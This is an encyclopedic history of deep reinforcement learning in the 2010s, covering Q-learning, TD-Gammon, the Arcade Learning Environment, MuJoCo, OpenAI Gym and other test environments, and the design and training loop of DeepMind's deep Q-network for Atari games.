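# The deep reinforcement learning boom of the 2010s: computing power, game-playing agents and reward design

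## Reinforcement learning before 2012

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. The program tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its later choices, but nobody shows it the right action. Deep reinforcement learning uses a deep neural network, a function with several layers of adjustable weights, either to estimate how good the program's options are or to choose among them.

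The deep RL boom has a fairly definite start. In 2012, researchers at the University of Alberta released the Arcade Learning Environment, software that turns games for the Atari 2600 console into RL tasks. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) describes how the London company DeepMind trained a network to play seven of those games from the screen image. Most of the growth came after 2015, but the ideas were much older. Researchers had combined neural networks with RL around 1990, with one famous success, and then most of them had abandoned the approach for reasons that looked sound at the time.

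### Rewards, returns and Q-values

In reinforcement learning, a learning program called the agent acts on an environment, which in this history is usually a game or a simulator. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the arrangement of pieces on a board. The agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, which is a single number. In an Atari game, the reward is the change in the score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes.

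Good play often means passing up a reward now for a larger one later, so the agent does not maximise the next reward. It maximises the return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones marked down:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a point received after ten steps counts for about 0.35 of a point received immediately.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the return to expect from taking that action and acting well afterwards. An agent that knew every Q-value would not need to plan at all: it could compare the actions open to it and take the one with the highest number. True Q-values obey an identity called the Bellman equation:

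Q(s, a) = average of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a is the action, r is the reward that follows, and s′ is the next state. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and the average is over chance events in the environment. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

Q-learning turns this identity into a learning rule. The bibliography on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Reinforcement Learning* page lists the journal paper of that name, by Chris Watkins and Peter Dayan, under 1992. The agent starts with arbitrary guesses, and after every step it moves one guess a little way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, which it computes from its other guesses:

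new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

The step size α (alpha) sets how far the guess moves toward the target. Suppose the old guess is 2, the reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, the best value in the next state is 5 and the step size is 0.1. The target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 3.5 above the old guess. The guess rises by a tenth of that gap, 0.35, to 2.35.

The 5 in that calculation is itself an estimate that later updates will revise, since Q-learning builds estimates from other estimates. The agent also has to try actions that look poor, or it would never find out that a low estimate was wrong. A common way to do this is to act at random a small fraction of the time. Q-learning can handle this because it is off-policy, meaning that it estimates the value of the best play known so far even while the agent behaves differently.

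### Why a table of values fails

The simplest way to store Q-values is a table with one cell for each pair of state and action. This works for a small maze, but Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, puts the number of states in backgammon at more than 10²⁰. An Atari frame has 210 × 160 pixels and a palette of 128 colours, so the number of possible frames has roughly 70,800 digits. Nearly all of those frames are noise that no game would show, but a table would still be impractical for the rest because it does not generalise. If the ball is one pixel further left, the agent has to use a different cell, which contains nothing it learned from the neighbouring one.

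The remedy is a function approximator, a formula with adjustable weights that takes a description of the state and returns estimated values. A linear approximator multiplies each feature, such as the number of exposed pieces, by a weight and adds up the results. A neural network is non-linear. It passes weighted sums through further layers and can form its own features during training. With either kind, one update changes the values of many states.

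A convolutional network is the natural choice for images. Its first layer slides a small grid of weights across the picture and records how strongly each patch matches the pattern in the grid. Because the layer uses the same weights at every position, it needs few weights for its size, and an edge or a ball produces the same response wherever it appears. Later layers process the output of earlier ones in the same way, so they can respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The last layer uses the result to produce an answer, such as the name of an object or one Q-value for each possible action.

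Training a convolutional network takes a very large number of multiplications and additions, most of which don't depend on one another. A graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip designed to draw images in video games, can do many of these calculations at once, so it can train the network many times faster than an ordinary processor.

The 2012 ImageNet competition drew wide attention to convolutional networks and to training on GPUs. Entrants wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network that they had trained on two GPUs. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Mnih and colleagues cite advances in computer vision as a motive for their deep RL work, and they cropped their Atari images to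 squares because the GPU code they reused from the ImageNet network required square inputs.

### TD-Gammon

The best-known success of neural networks in RL before 2012 was TD-Gammon, a program that Gerald Tesauro built at IBM in the early 1990s. It learned backgammon by playing against itself. Its network estimated from a board position how the game would end, and the program chose moves for both sides by using the network to rate every position that a legal move could lead to. The network learned by temporal-difference (TD) learning, a close relative of Q-learning. After each move, TD learning adjusts the weights to bring the previous estimate closer to the new one. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the new estimate.

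TD-Gammon began with random weights, so it played at random, and its early games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 for games between people. After a few thousand games it had learned elementary tactics. Tesauro reports that a network with 40 hidden units, given only the raw board as input, matched his earlier program Neurogammon after 200,000 training games. Neurogammon had learned from expert games and won the 1989 Computer Olympiad. He then added Neurogammon's hand-made features to the network's inputs, and later versions also searched a short way ahead. In late 1991 the program lost 13 points over 51 games against leading players. The next version lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992, and a third lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

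TD-Gammon's match scores support near-parity with the best human backgammon players, though Mnih and colleagues call it superhuman. Kit Woolsey, one of the top players of the time, thought its positional judgement far better than his own, and tournament players gave up a standard opening move after its analysis favoured another. The program's features and training method matter as much to the later history as its strength. The version given only the raw board reached no more than a strong intermediate level, and mastery came with hand-designed features. TD-Gammon also learned the values of positions, not of actions, from games it played with its own current policy, a setting in which training is more stable than in Q-learning.

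### Chess, Go and the luck of the dice

Results on other games were disappointing. Thrun's *Learning To Play the Game of Chess* describes NeuroChess, which had more help than TD-Gammon, with hand-designed board features and a second network that had learned typical sequences of play from 120,000 expert games. It won 316 of 2,400 games, about 13%, against the free program GNU-Chess when both searched equally deep. When GNU-Chess searched four levels deep and NeuroChess two, NeuroChess won 11 of 2,400. NeuroChess tended to move its queen to the centre of the board in the opening. Grandmasters do that only when the queen is safe there, so a central queen was correlated with winning in the expert games. The network learned this correlation but not that the queen had to be safe.

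In *Temporal Difference Learning of Position Evaluation in the Game of Go*, Schraudolph, Dayan and Sejnowski first copied Tesauro's design for the small 9 × 9 board. Their network needed 659,000 games to narrowly beat Wally, a weak public-domain program. They did much better with a convolutional network of fewer than 500 weights, which within 3,000 games beat a commercial program set to a low playing level. They trained this very small network by RL in the early 1990s, both against existing Go programs and by self-play. Attempts at checkers were no more successful, and Mnih and colleagues write that this led to a widespread belief that TD-Gammon was a special case.

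There were decent arguments for that belief. Dice force a self-playing program into varied positions, whereas in a game without chance it may keep playing the same narrow set of games and never discover that its strategy is bad. Dice also make the value of a position change smoothly, since a small difference on the board makes a small difference to the odds, and smooth functions are easier for neural networks to learn. Tesauro also found that simple linear rules, such as counting an exposed piece as bad, were enough to play backgammon better than a beginner, and he doubted that the same would hold in chess or Go.

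Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, trained a backgammon player without reinforcement learning. They started a network of 3,980 weights at zero, let it play a slightly mutated copy of itself, and moved the weights 5% of the way towards the copy whenever the copy won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences. They concluded that TD-Gammon's success owed more to the game and to self-play than to the learning rule. The experiment shows that backgammon was an unusually forgiving place to test TD learning, but not that TD learning added nothing, since their player was much weaker than later versions of TD-Gammon and Tesauro disagreed with part of the comparison.

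### How the estimates can run away

The other reason for distrust was mathematical, as a small example shows. An approximator with a single weight w gives one state the value w and a second state the value 2w. The first state always leads to the second and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero and w should be zero. If w starts at 10, with a discount of 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, the first update in the first state has a target of 0.9 × 20 = 18. This is 8 more than the current value, so w rises to 10.8. The increase also raises the value of the second state, and therefore the next target. Each update in the first state multiplies w by 1.08, so after thirty updates w is about 100 and still growing.

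Updating the second state as often as the first fixes the problem in this case. If the game ends there with no reward, the second state's target is zero, and its update lowers w by 40%, which more than cancels the rise. More generally, Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) proved in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* that TD learning with linear approximators converges if it samples states as often as the system visits them, but can diverge if the sampling follows another distribution. Off-policy learning samples from another distribution because the agent behaves differently from the policy whose values it is estimating.

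With a neural network, even on-policy TD learning loses its convergence guarantee. The same 1997 work found that non-linear approximation can make classical TD learning diverge, according to Agazzi and Lu (2019) in *TD Learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation*. Q-learning with a neural network is both off-policy and non-linear, so it meets neither condition of the convergence proof.

Divergence is possible but not necessarily the usual outcome. TD-Gammon trained well with a non-linear network and no guarantee. The linear theory was also limited in scope. As Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver point out in *KnightCap*, it assumes that the choice of actions does not depend on the weights, which is not true of an agent that is improving its play.

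Linear methods had the better theory, and in board games they were also faster. A strong chess program examines a vast number of positions before each move, so it must evaluate each one quickly, and Thrun found that his network took about a hundred times as long as an optimised linear formula. KnightCap, a chess program with a linear evaluation and a rich set of hand-written features, rose from a rating of 1650 to 2150, human master level, in 308 games over three days on an internet chess server. According to Mnih and colleagues, most RL research after the divergence results used linear approximators, and most successful applications to images or speech combined them with features that people had designed. But somebody had to invent the features for each new task, and they limited how well the agent could perform. Aske Plaat, a computer scientist who worked on game programs through this period,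 recalls in *Learning to Play* (2020) that neural networks were "widely viewed to be too slow and too inaccurate" for games, a view he says the theses of many stubborn students had confirmed.

### The forerunners of 2013

Some researchers kept working with neural networks regardless, and DeepMind's 2013 agent drew heavily on their work. In the early 1990s Long-Ji Lin combined Q-learning with a simple neural network and with experience replay, the practice of storing past steps and training on them again, which DeepMind later adopted. His agents received a short list of numbers describing the state, so they did not have to interpret images.

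Martin Riedmiller's neural fitted Q iteration, published in 2005, is the closest ancestor of the deep Q-learning of the 2010s. It uses the current network to compute a Q-learning target for every step in a recorded data set, fits the network to those targets by ordinary regression, and then repeats the process with new targets. The targets stay fixed during each fit instead of changing with every network update. The method was limited by the computation it required, because each round goes through the entire data set. The work per round therefore grows in proportion to the number of recorded steps, and learning from video needs many steps.

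Riedmiller, who also co-wrote the 2013 paper, had already applied reinforcement learning to camera images. In 2010 he and Sascha Lange trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress a picture into a few numbers and reconstruct it, and then ran fitted Q iteration on the compressed version. This method handled simple real-world control tasks. But the autoencoder learned to reproduce pictures without any information about reward, so it could lose details that hardly affect the reconstruction but that the agent may need to choose its next move, such as a ball a few pixels wide.

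## Games and simulators as training environments

Around 2010, researchers who wanted to train agents on images had no common set of test tasks. Those who chose Atari games usually studied one or two, in simplified form. One group wrote code to pick out the objects in *Pitfall!*, and another built its own simulator for *Pong* and *Frogger*. A method that worked might have done so only because its inventors had fitted it to the game. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) gave researchers a single interface to dozens of games. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes the software and a procedure for testing agents on games that played no part in their design.

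### From cartridge to learning task

The Atari 2600 went on sale in 1977. Its cartridges hold two to four kilobytes of game code, and the console has 128 bytes of working memory. The ALE runs these games on Stella, an open-source emulator, which is a program that imitates the console's hardware so that the original game code works unchanged on an ordinary computer. A person using Stella moves a joystick and watches the screen. The ALE puts a learning program in that person's place, and one game then proceeds as follows:

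1. A reset command starts the game. The episode, meaning one complete run of the task, begins on the next frame.
2. The agent receives the 160 × 210 screen image. It can also ask for the contents of the console's memory.
3. The agent chooses one of 18 actions. The joystick has three positions on each of its two axes, which makes nine, and the player can hold each with the button pressed or released.
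4. Stella advances the game by a frame, and the ALE returns the change in score as the reward.
5. The cycle repeats from the second step until the game ends or reaches a preset number of frames.

The score appears on the screen only as an image of digits, so someone has to write a short piece of code for each game that reads the score from the console's memory and detects when play ends. Little else in the interface depends on the game. The frame limit is needed for a few games, such as *Tennis*, that a player can prolong forever by never serving.

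The ALE can also save the console's complete state and restore it later, so a program can try a move, see the result, and go back to try another.

A real Atari 2600 console draws 60 frames a second, while the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) can run at up to 6,000. In Bellemare and colleagues' experiments, each learning trial consisted of 5,000 training games with a limit of five minutes each. If every game ran to the limit, a trial would take more than 17 days at the console's speed and a little over four hours at the ALE's full speed, not counting the learning program's calculations. They ran 30 trials for each of five learning methods on each of 55 games, for a total of 8,250 trials.

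This speed mattered because an RL agent has to produce its own experience. A program that learns to label photographs can reuse the same collection, but an agent that improves its play needs new games to find out what the improved play leads to. A physical robot gathers experience in real time, wears out, and needs a person to reset it after each failure. The emulator has none of these problems, and its developers released it as free software along with the code for their own agents.

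Games in the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) are also perfectly repeatable. The console has no source of random numbers, so a game always starts in the same state and the same joystick movements always produce the same result. This makes experiments easy to check, but it also lets an agent score well by memorising one good sequence of moves without reacting to the screen. For this reason, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues introduced a version with some randomness in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017). They report that hundreds of papers had used the ALE by then.

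### Why Atari games, and why so many

Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure general competence, the ability of one method to learn many different tasks without an expert adjusting it. They wanted the test tasks to be varied enough to support a claim of generality, individually interesting enough to resemble something an agent might meet in practice, and made by an independent party.

Atari games are varied, since companies produced over 500 of them, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventures. The demand for tasks designed independently of the researchers was more unusual. Researchers had run RL competitions since 2004, but they had also supplied most of the tasks, and they kept reusing old ones such as Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. Someone who designs both the learner and the test can easily pick a test that suits the learner,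 even without meaning to.

*Pong* shows how a game made for customers differs from one made for research. In researchers' versions, the agent typically received five or six numbers, such as the position of the ball, and an episode lasted 200 to 1,000 steps. In the Atari version, the agent receives full images, and a game can easily last 10,000 steps. The paddle also responds so oddly that predicting its position requires the last 18 joystick actions. No researcher would have designed a test with that quirk, but real equipment has many like it.

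Using games made independently of researchers also has a drawback. The programmers who wrote the games decided what earned points, and they were trying to entertain people at home. A high score therefore reflects skilful play only to the extent that their scoring rules happened to reward it.

The Alberta group divided the games into two sets to guard against methods that worked only on the games used to develop them. They used five games (*Asterix*, *Beam Rider*, *Freeway*, *Seaquest* and *Space Invaders*) to choose settings such as the step size and the rate of random exploration, then fixed those settings and ran the methods on 50 other games. To pick the 50, they started from Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari titles and drew at random from the 123 that had their own article, a single-player mode and suitable content, and ran in the ALE. The agent learned every test game from scratch, so the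 second set tested whether the same method and settings would work on a game that nobody had used to choose them.

### What the methods of 2012 could do

The learning agents used Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning whose target uses the action that the agent actually takes next instead of the best one. The approximator was linear, so performance depended heavily on the features, and the group compared five sets of them:

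- *Basic* removes the static background, divides the screen into 16 × 14 tiles, and records which of the 128 colours appear in each tile. This gives 28,672 yes-or-no features.
- *BASS* reduces the palette to eight colours and adds every pair of features, so that a weight can attach to a combination such as a green player here and a red object there.
- *DISCO* tries to detect moving objects, sort them into classes, and record their positions and velocities.
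- *LSH* uses random projections to group screens that look alike.
- *RAM* ignores the screen and reads the 1,024 bits of the console's memory, again with all pairs.

For comparison, the group ran three trivial policies. One pressed buttons at random, another held a single action throughout the game, and a third held a single action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. For the second and third, the group reported the best action's score in each game, which gave these policies some benefit of hindsight. At least one learner beat all the trivial policies in 40 of the 55 games. In a few of the others, such as *Double Dunk*, a policy that did nothing scored highest because it lost no points.

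No feature set was best in every game, though BASS had the top score in 17. The RAM agent did no better than the agents that saw images, although the memory holds the complete state of the game. Apparently the layout of a screen contains structure that a linear formula cannot easily extract from the bits. DISCO did reasonably well on the five tuning games but fell far behind on the rest, so a test on those five alone would have hidden its weakness.

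The group also tested two planning programs, which did not learn but used the emulator to look ahead. Exhaustive search is impractical because one second of play, with 18 possible actions on each of 60 frames, has about 10⁷⁵ possible continuations. Their breadth-first search, which examined every branch equally, could look about a third of a second ahead. The other program used UCT, a method already well known from computer Go. UCT simulates many continuations from the present position, spending most of them on moves that have scored well so far and occasionally returning to neglected ones. It ran 500 simulations for each decision and looked up to 300 frames, or five seconds, ahead.

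The following scores, from Bellemare and colleagues, are averages per game.

| Game | Best trivial policy | Best linear learner | UCT search |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong* | −20.8 | −19.0 | 21.0 |
| *Breakout* | 3.0 | 5.2 | 364.4 |
| *Seaquest* | 451.1 | 664.8 | 5,132.4 |
| *Asterix* | 650.0 | 987.3 | 290,700.0 |
| *Freeway* | 22.5 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.3 | 10.7 | 0.0 |

In *Pong*, which ends when one side has 21 points, the best learner lost 21 to 2 on average, and UCT won 21 to 0. In 49 of the 55 games, at least one of the two search programs beat every learner and every trivial policy. In four of the six exceptions, including *Freeway* and *Montezuma's Revenge*, points are rare and a search of a few seconds finds none.

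Search was not a practical way to play the games. Each decision took about 15 seconds and covered five frames, a twelfth of a second of play, so a five-minute game took around 15 hours. The search programs also had a perfect copy of the game that they could rewind, which a learner playing forwards does not have. But the comparison showed that far higher scores were possible in most games, often by looking only a few seconds ahead. The learners' low scores were therefore due more to the learning methods than to the difficulty of the games.

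The comparison between the learners and people was much less clear. The group published scores for one person who had never played Atari games before and who played five episodes of each selected game. The best learner beat this beginner in all five games listed, including *H.E.R.O.* by 6,459 to 6,087, but the group says it was not trying to set an accurate human standard.

Comparing agents across games needed some arithmetic too, because 20 points is a good result in *Freeway* and almost nothing in *Asterix*. Their solution was to rescale each score between two reference points:

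normalised score = (score − low) / (high − low)

They tried several choices for the low and high points of the scoring scale and found that an average over games can mislead, whatever the result. On one such average, LSH looked far better than the other feature sets solely because of its result in *Zaxxon*. This apparent advantage disappeared when they used the median. They were wary of using human scores as a reference, since people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge of the world to the game. Later Atari papers nevertheless usually used a human-normalised score, in which random play is 0% and a human tester is 100%.

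### MuJoCo and continuous control

In continuous control problems, an agent chooses each action from a continuous range, such as the torque of a robot's motor, rather than from a short list, such as the moves of a joystick. The standard simulator for these problems was MuJoCo (Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact), a physics engine that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa presented in 2012. It calculates how jointed bodies move and what happens when they touch the ground or one another. In the usual tasks, the agent has to make a simulated animal or humanoid run, hop or walk. It receives the angles and speeds of the joints and returns a torque for each motor.

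Q-learning does not carry over directly to tasks controlled by continuous torques, because it searches a finite list of actions for the one with the highest value. Dividing each motor's range into three levels helps little, because a humanoid with 17 motors would have 3¹⁷, or about 129 million, combinations at every step. MuJoCo tasks became the main testing ground for methods that adjust a policy directly.

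A physics engine also has no score, so the researcher who builds the task has to write the reward, commonly the body's forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Continuous control therefore lacked the ALE's independently designed scores, and the people who tested the algorithms also decided what counted as success.

For most of the boom, Todorov's company sold licences for MuJoCo, with exceptions such as trial periods and student use, so a laboratory that wanted to repeat a published experiment might first have to buy the simulator. In 2017 OpenAI, a San Francisco laboratory founded at the end of 2015, released a set of similar tasks on a free physics engine, but MuJoCo remained the standard. DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021, made it free to use, and published the source code the next year.

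### OpenAI Gym and the common interface

By 2016 researchers could choose among many test environments, each with its own conventions. Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016), in *OpenAI Gym*, gathered a collection behind one interface in the programming language Python. The first release contained small textbook problems, arithmetic tasks such as adding long numbers, the Atari games through the ALE, Go on two board sizes, and robot tasks in MuJoCo. In each of them an agent plays an episode through the same few lines:

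```
observation = env.reset()
done = False
while not done:
    action = agent.act(observation)
    observation, reward, done, info = env.step(action)
```

The function `reset` starts an episode and returns the first observation. The function `step` passes one action to the environment and returns the next observation, the reward, a flag that is true when the episode has ended, and debugging information. A researcher can move an agent to another environment by changing the environment's name, if the agent can handle the new kinds of observation and action.

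Gym leaves the design of the agent to the user. Some algorithms learn after every step and others collect a batch of experience first, so a fixed template would have suited only some of them. Every environment has a version number so that researchers don't accidentally compare scores from different tasks. For example, CartPole-v0, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, becomes CartPole-v1 if its behaviour changes.

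Brockman and colleagues also argued for reporting how quickly an algorithm learns as well as its final score, because a laboratory can raise the final score just by using more computation. They set up a website with scoreboards and asked contributors to add a description and a link to their code. This was a substitute for the hidden test data used in other branches of machine learning, because checking an RL method on tasks its developers had not seen would have meant running everybody's code, which would have taken too much computation.

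Gym's main benefit was that it saved labour. *Unified Distributed Environment* (2022) reports that researchers could compare algorithms on a wide range of tasks without any work to connect them, but that Gym supported only one agent at a time. Gym's developers had listed multi-agent tasks as a future direction at its launch, but these had still not arrived six years later. The interface nevertheless outlived the original project. The Farama Foundation, a non-profit organisation, continues it as Gymnasium, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) describe in *Gymnasium* as a standard interface for RL environments.

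### Three-dimensional worlds and StarCraft

In most Atari games the screen shows nearly everything that matters, whereas a robot with a camera sees only what is in front of it. Kempka, Wydmuch and colleagues (2016) at Poznan University of Technology gave this difference as their reason for building ViZDoom, a test bed based on the 1993 shooting game *Doom*. Earlier research on shooting games had mostly given programs the positions of walls, enemies and items, but a ViZDoom agent can learn from the picture alone.

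The Polish group compared seven game engines before choosing *Doom*. Speed was one of their requirements, because they didn't want the game to hold up learning. *Doom* normally runs at 35 frames a second, but ViZDoom can produce nearly 7,000 at low resolution on one processor core, so drawing a frame takes negligible time compared with training any reasonably complex network. The game can also pause until the agent chooses an action, so a slow agent doesn't miss any of the game.

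ViZDoom also let researchers design their own scenarios, with new maps, goals and rewards. In the simplest one, a monster stands somewhere along the opposite wall of a room, and the agent can step left, step right or shoot. The agent receives 101 points for a kill and loses 5 for a missed shot and 1 for every action. The penalties encourage the agent to kill the monster quickly and with a single bullet. Agents with a convolutional network learned this task from images of 60 × 45 pixels, and learned faster when they repeated each action over several frames instead of choosing a new one every frame.

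Full matches were much harder. In contests in 2016 and 2017, programs fought one another using only the screen image (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018, *ViZDoom Competitions*). Reinforcement learning produced capable players, but they could not yet compete successfully with people.

DeepMind released a first-person environment, DeepMind Lab, in December 2016. It runs on the engine of the 1999 game *Quake III Arena*, which the ViZDoom group had considered and rejected, partly because it had no scripting tools. DeepMind added an RL interface and tools for making levels. According to *DeepMind Lab* (2016), the engine advances only when the agent has chosen its action, as in ViZDoom. The main addition was a set of navigation problems, in the style of robotics and animal psychology, in which an agent has to explore a maze and find its way. In *Unity* (2018), Juliani, Berges and colleagues criticize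 the old engine because its graphics and physics are far from realistic and it allows only a first-person view. They were presenting a rival platform, but both limits follow from the choice of engine.

Microsoft's Project Malmo, also from 2016, used *Minecraft*, a game in which players dig up blocks, make tools and build things. A *Minecraft* world has no fixed purpose, unlike a maze or a shooting scene, so researchers could use Malmo to set different missions in the same world, from walking to a target to working with a human player.

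In August 2017, DeepMind and Blizzard, the publisher of StarCraft II, released a learning environment for the game. A player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army, but sees only the parts of the map near their own units. DeepMind counted about 100 million possible actions at a single step, because most commands include a point on the screen. The result of an early decision may not show for thousands of steps. The release included recordings of human games and seven small exercises that each isolate one part of the game, such as collecting minerals. DeepMind's first agents made progress on some of the exercises but learned no workable strategy for the full game.

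Procgen, which OpenAI released in December 2019, addressed a weakness that dated back to the ALE. An Atari agent is normally tested on the same levels it was trained on, in the same order, so a high score may reflect skill or familiarity. Procgen consists of 16 simple games that generate a new level from every random seed, so researchers can train an agent on a limited number of levels and test it on others. OpenAI found that agents trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, and that in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the difference disappeared. Procgen therefore tested whether a trained agent could handle unfamiliar levels, whereas the ALE's five-and-fifty split had tested whether a method would work on a new game after fresh training.

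### OpenAI Universe

In December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, an ambitious but unsuccessful attempt to turn almost any computer program into an RL task. The agent received the pixels of a remote desktop and sent back key presses and mouse movements, as a person would. Universe didn't require changes to the program or access to its code. At the launch OpenAI announced more than a thousand environments, including browser games, web tasks such as filling in forms, and commercial video games. OpenAI hoped that an agent with experience of so many programs would learn new ones quickly.

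Because of this design, Universe lacked most of what had made the ALE useful. A program on a remote desktop runs at its normal speed, so Universe could not run weeks of play in hours. The program also did not wait for the agent to act, and connection delays meant that an action might arrive late or a screen might be out of date, which made experiments hard to repeat. For many games, the only way to obtain a reward was to use another program to read the score from the image.

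The agents of 2016 were not ready for OpenAI's Universe because they began by acting at random, and random key presses and clicks almost never complete a form or a purchase. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI at the time, said in a 2022 interview that the project had come far too early because an agent starting from nothing received too few rewards to learn. OpenAI eventually withdrew support for Universe and directed users to Gym Retro, a 2018 package of emulated console games. Gym Retro had a far narrower range of tasks and, like the ALE, used fast emulators and saved states.

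### The order in which environments rose

In the survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026) used software to sort 2,183 papers on RL environments by subject and by the abilities the tasks demand, and examined more than 200 notable environments in detail. They place Atari games and other tasks with image input first, from 2015 to 2017. Continuous control and multi-agent games such as StarCraft II come next, from 2017 to 2022, followed by environments based on language, web pages and software.

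Games supplied the famous results of the boom, but simulated robotics and continuous control were studied more often. In work without language models, these made up 30.4% of the environments between 2015 and 2019, compared with 12.6% for games. From 2020 onwards, robotics fell to 15.9% and games to 3.0%, while problems such as routing, scheduling and the management of computer systems rose to 48.6%.

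These are shares of a growing literature, so a smaller percentage does not by itself mean that fewer people worked on games. The survey also describes 2015 to 2017 as overwhelmingly dominated by games, which is hard to reconcile with its own figures, perhaps partly because the narrative follows the milestones that lead to language models while the percentages come from the wider literature. Some of the dates are inconsistent too, with MuJoCo listed under 2012 in one table and 2015 in another.

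Luo and colleagues acknowledge that publication bias towards language models affects their results and that the recent turn to industrial problems may reflect short-term demand. They also argue that harder environments drove algorithmic progress, but a count of papers cannot establish this. The first years of the ALE provide a useful check on the claim, since the games, emulator and scoring rules were all available in 2012 and the best linear learner still lost at *Pong* by 19 points.

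## How the deep Q-network learned Atari games

In the original Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) experiments of 2012, the best linear learner lost at *Pong* by 19 points on average. A year later, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) won the same game by 20. It used no hand-made features. Mnih and colleagues trained it with Q-learning, which could, in theory, diverge when combined with a neural network. In February 2015, DeepMind published a second version in *Nature*, with a larger network, an extra technique to stabilise training, and 49 games instead of seven. Both versions take in recent screen images and output one Q-value for each joystick action. Both learn each game separately, starting from random weights.

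### From the screen to the joystick

The emulator produces a colour image of 210 × 160 pixels. DeepMind's program converts it to grey, shrinks it to 110 × 84, and crops it to an 84 × 84 square that roughly covers the playing area. The crop is needed only because of the GPU code. These steps reduce each frame from 33,600 coloured pixels to 7,056 grey ones.

The program stacks the last four frames the agent has seen into one input of 84 × 84 × 4 numbers so that the network can detect motion. A single frame of *Pong* shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. When choosing a move, the agent can't use information that appeared only in earlier frames than these four.

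The 2013 network processes the stack in four stages:

1. Sixteen filters of 8 × 8 pixels slide across the images four pixels at a time and produce 16 maps of 20 × 20 numbers.
2. Thirty-two filters of 4 × 4 slide across those maps two positions at a time and produce 32 maps of 9 × 9.
3. A layer of 256 units follows, each of which combines all 2,592 numbers from the previous stage.
4. The output layer has one unit for each action that is valid in the game, between 4 and 18 of them.

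After each of the first three stages, the network replaces negative numbers with zero, which makes it non-linear. For a game with 18 actions, the network has about 680,000 weights, all but a few per cent in the third stage. The 2015 network had three convolutional layers and about 1.5 million weights, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015).

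Some earlier Q-networks, including Riedmiller's, took the action as part of the input and returned a single value, so comparing 18 actions meant running the network 18 times. DQN has one output per action, so it computes all the values in a single run.

Under a rule called ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest value. In 2013 ε started at 1, which made play completely random, then fell steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. DeepMind set it to 0.05 for the tests.

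The agent sees and chooses an action on every fourth frame, and the emulator repeats that action on the frames in between. Running the emulator takes far less computation than running the network, so frame skipping lets the agent play about four times as many games in the same time. The lasers in *Space Invaders* blink, and an agent that looked at every fourth frame never saw them, so Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game. This was the only setting they changed between games. Parr (2025), in *DQN and Atari Games (Intro to Deep RL)*, describes another remedy for flickering objects, which is to combine two adjacent frames by keeping the larger value of each pixel.

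### The loss and the training loop

Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ (theta), to make its Q-values agree better with the Bellman equation. For one step of play, in which the agent took action a in state s, received reward r and arrived in state s′, the program computes a target y and a loss:

y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

loss = (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

If the game ended at that step, the target is r. The weights θ⁻ produce the target. In the 2015 version they are an older copy of the network's weights, while the 2013 program listing uses the current weights.

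Gradient descent then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Each weight changes in proportion to the error, y − Q(s, a; θ), multiplied by how strongly the Q-value responds to that weight. The program treats y as a fixed number, like the correct label on a photograph, although it comes from a network that is still learning. The program corrects only the output for the action taken, because the step contains no information about what the other actions would have earned.

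The full training loop of the 2015 agent runs as follows:

1. The agent chooses an action by the ε-greedy rule.
2. The emulator carries it out over four frames and returns the change in score and the new image.
3. The program stores the step in a replay memory: the stack of frames before it, the action, the reward and the stack afterwards. The memory holds the last million steps, and new ones overwrite the oldest.
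4. The program draws 32 stored steps at random.
5. It computes a target for each and adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss.
6. At regular intervals, it copies the current weights into the separate network that computes the targets.

The 2013 version used the same loop without the last step. In 2015 DeepMind also limited the error y − Q to between −1 and 1 when calculating the weight changes, so that one very wrong estimate could not move the weights far.

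### What replay and the target network repair

Gradient descent on a neural network works best when the training examples are independent, but successive frames of a game are nearly identical. The agent's own choices make this worse. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action is currently to move left. Its new experience comes mostly from the left-hand side of the screen, and the network adapts to that side. If the preferred action switches to moving right, the training data shift to that side too. As a result, the weights can swing back and forth or get stuck.

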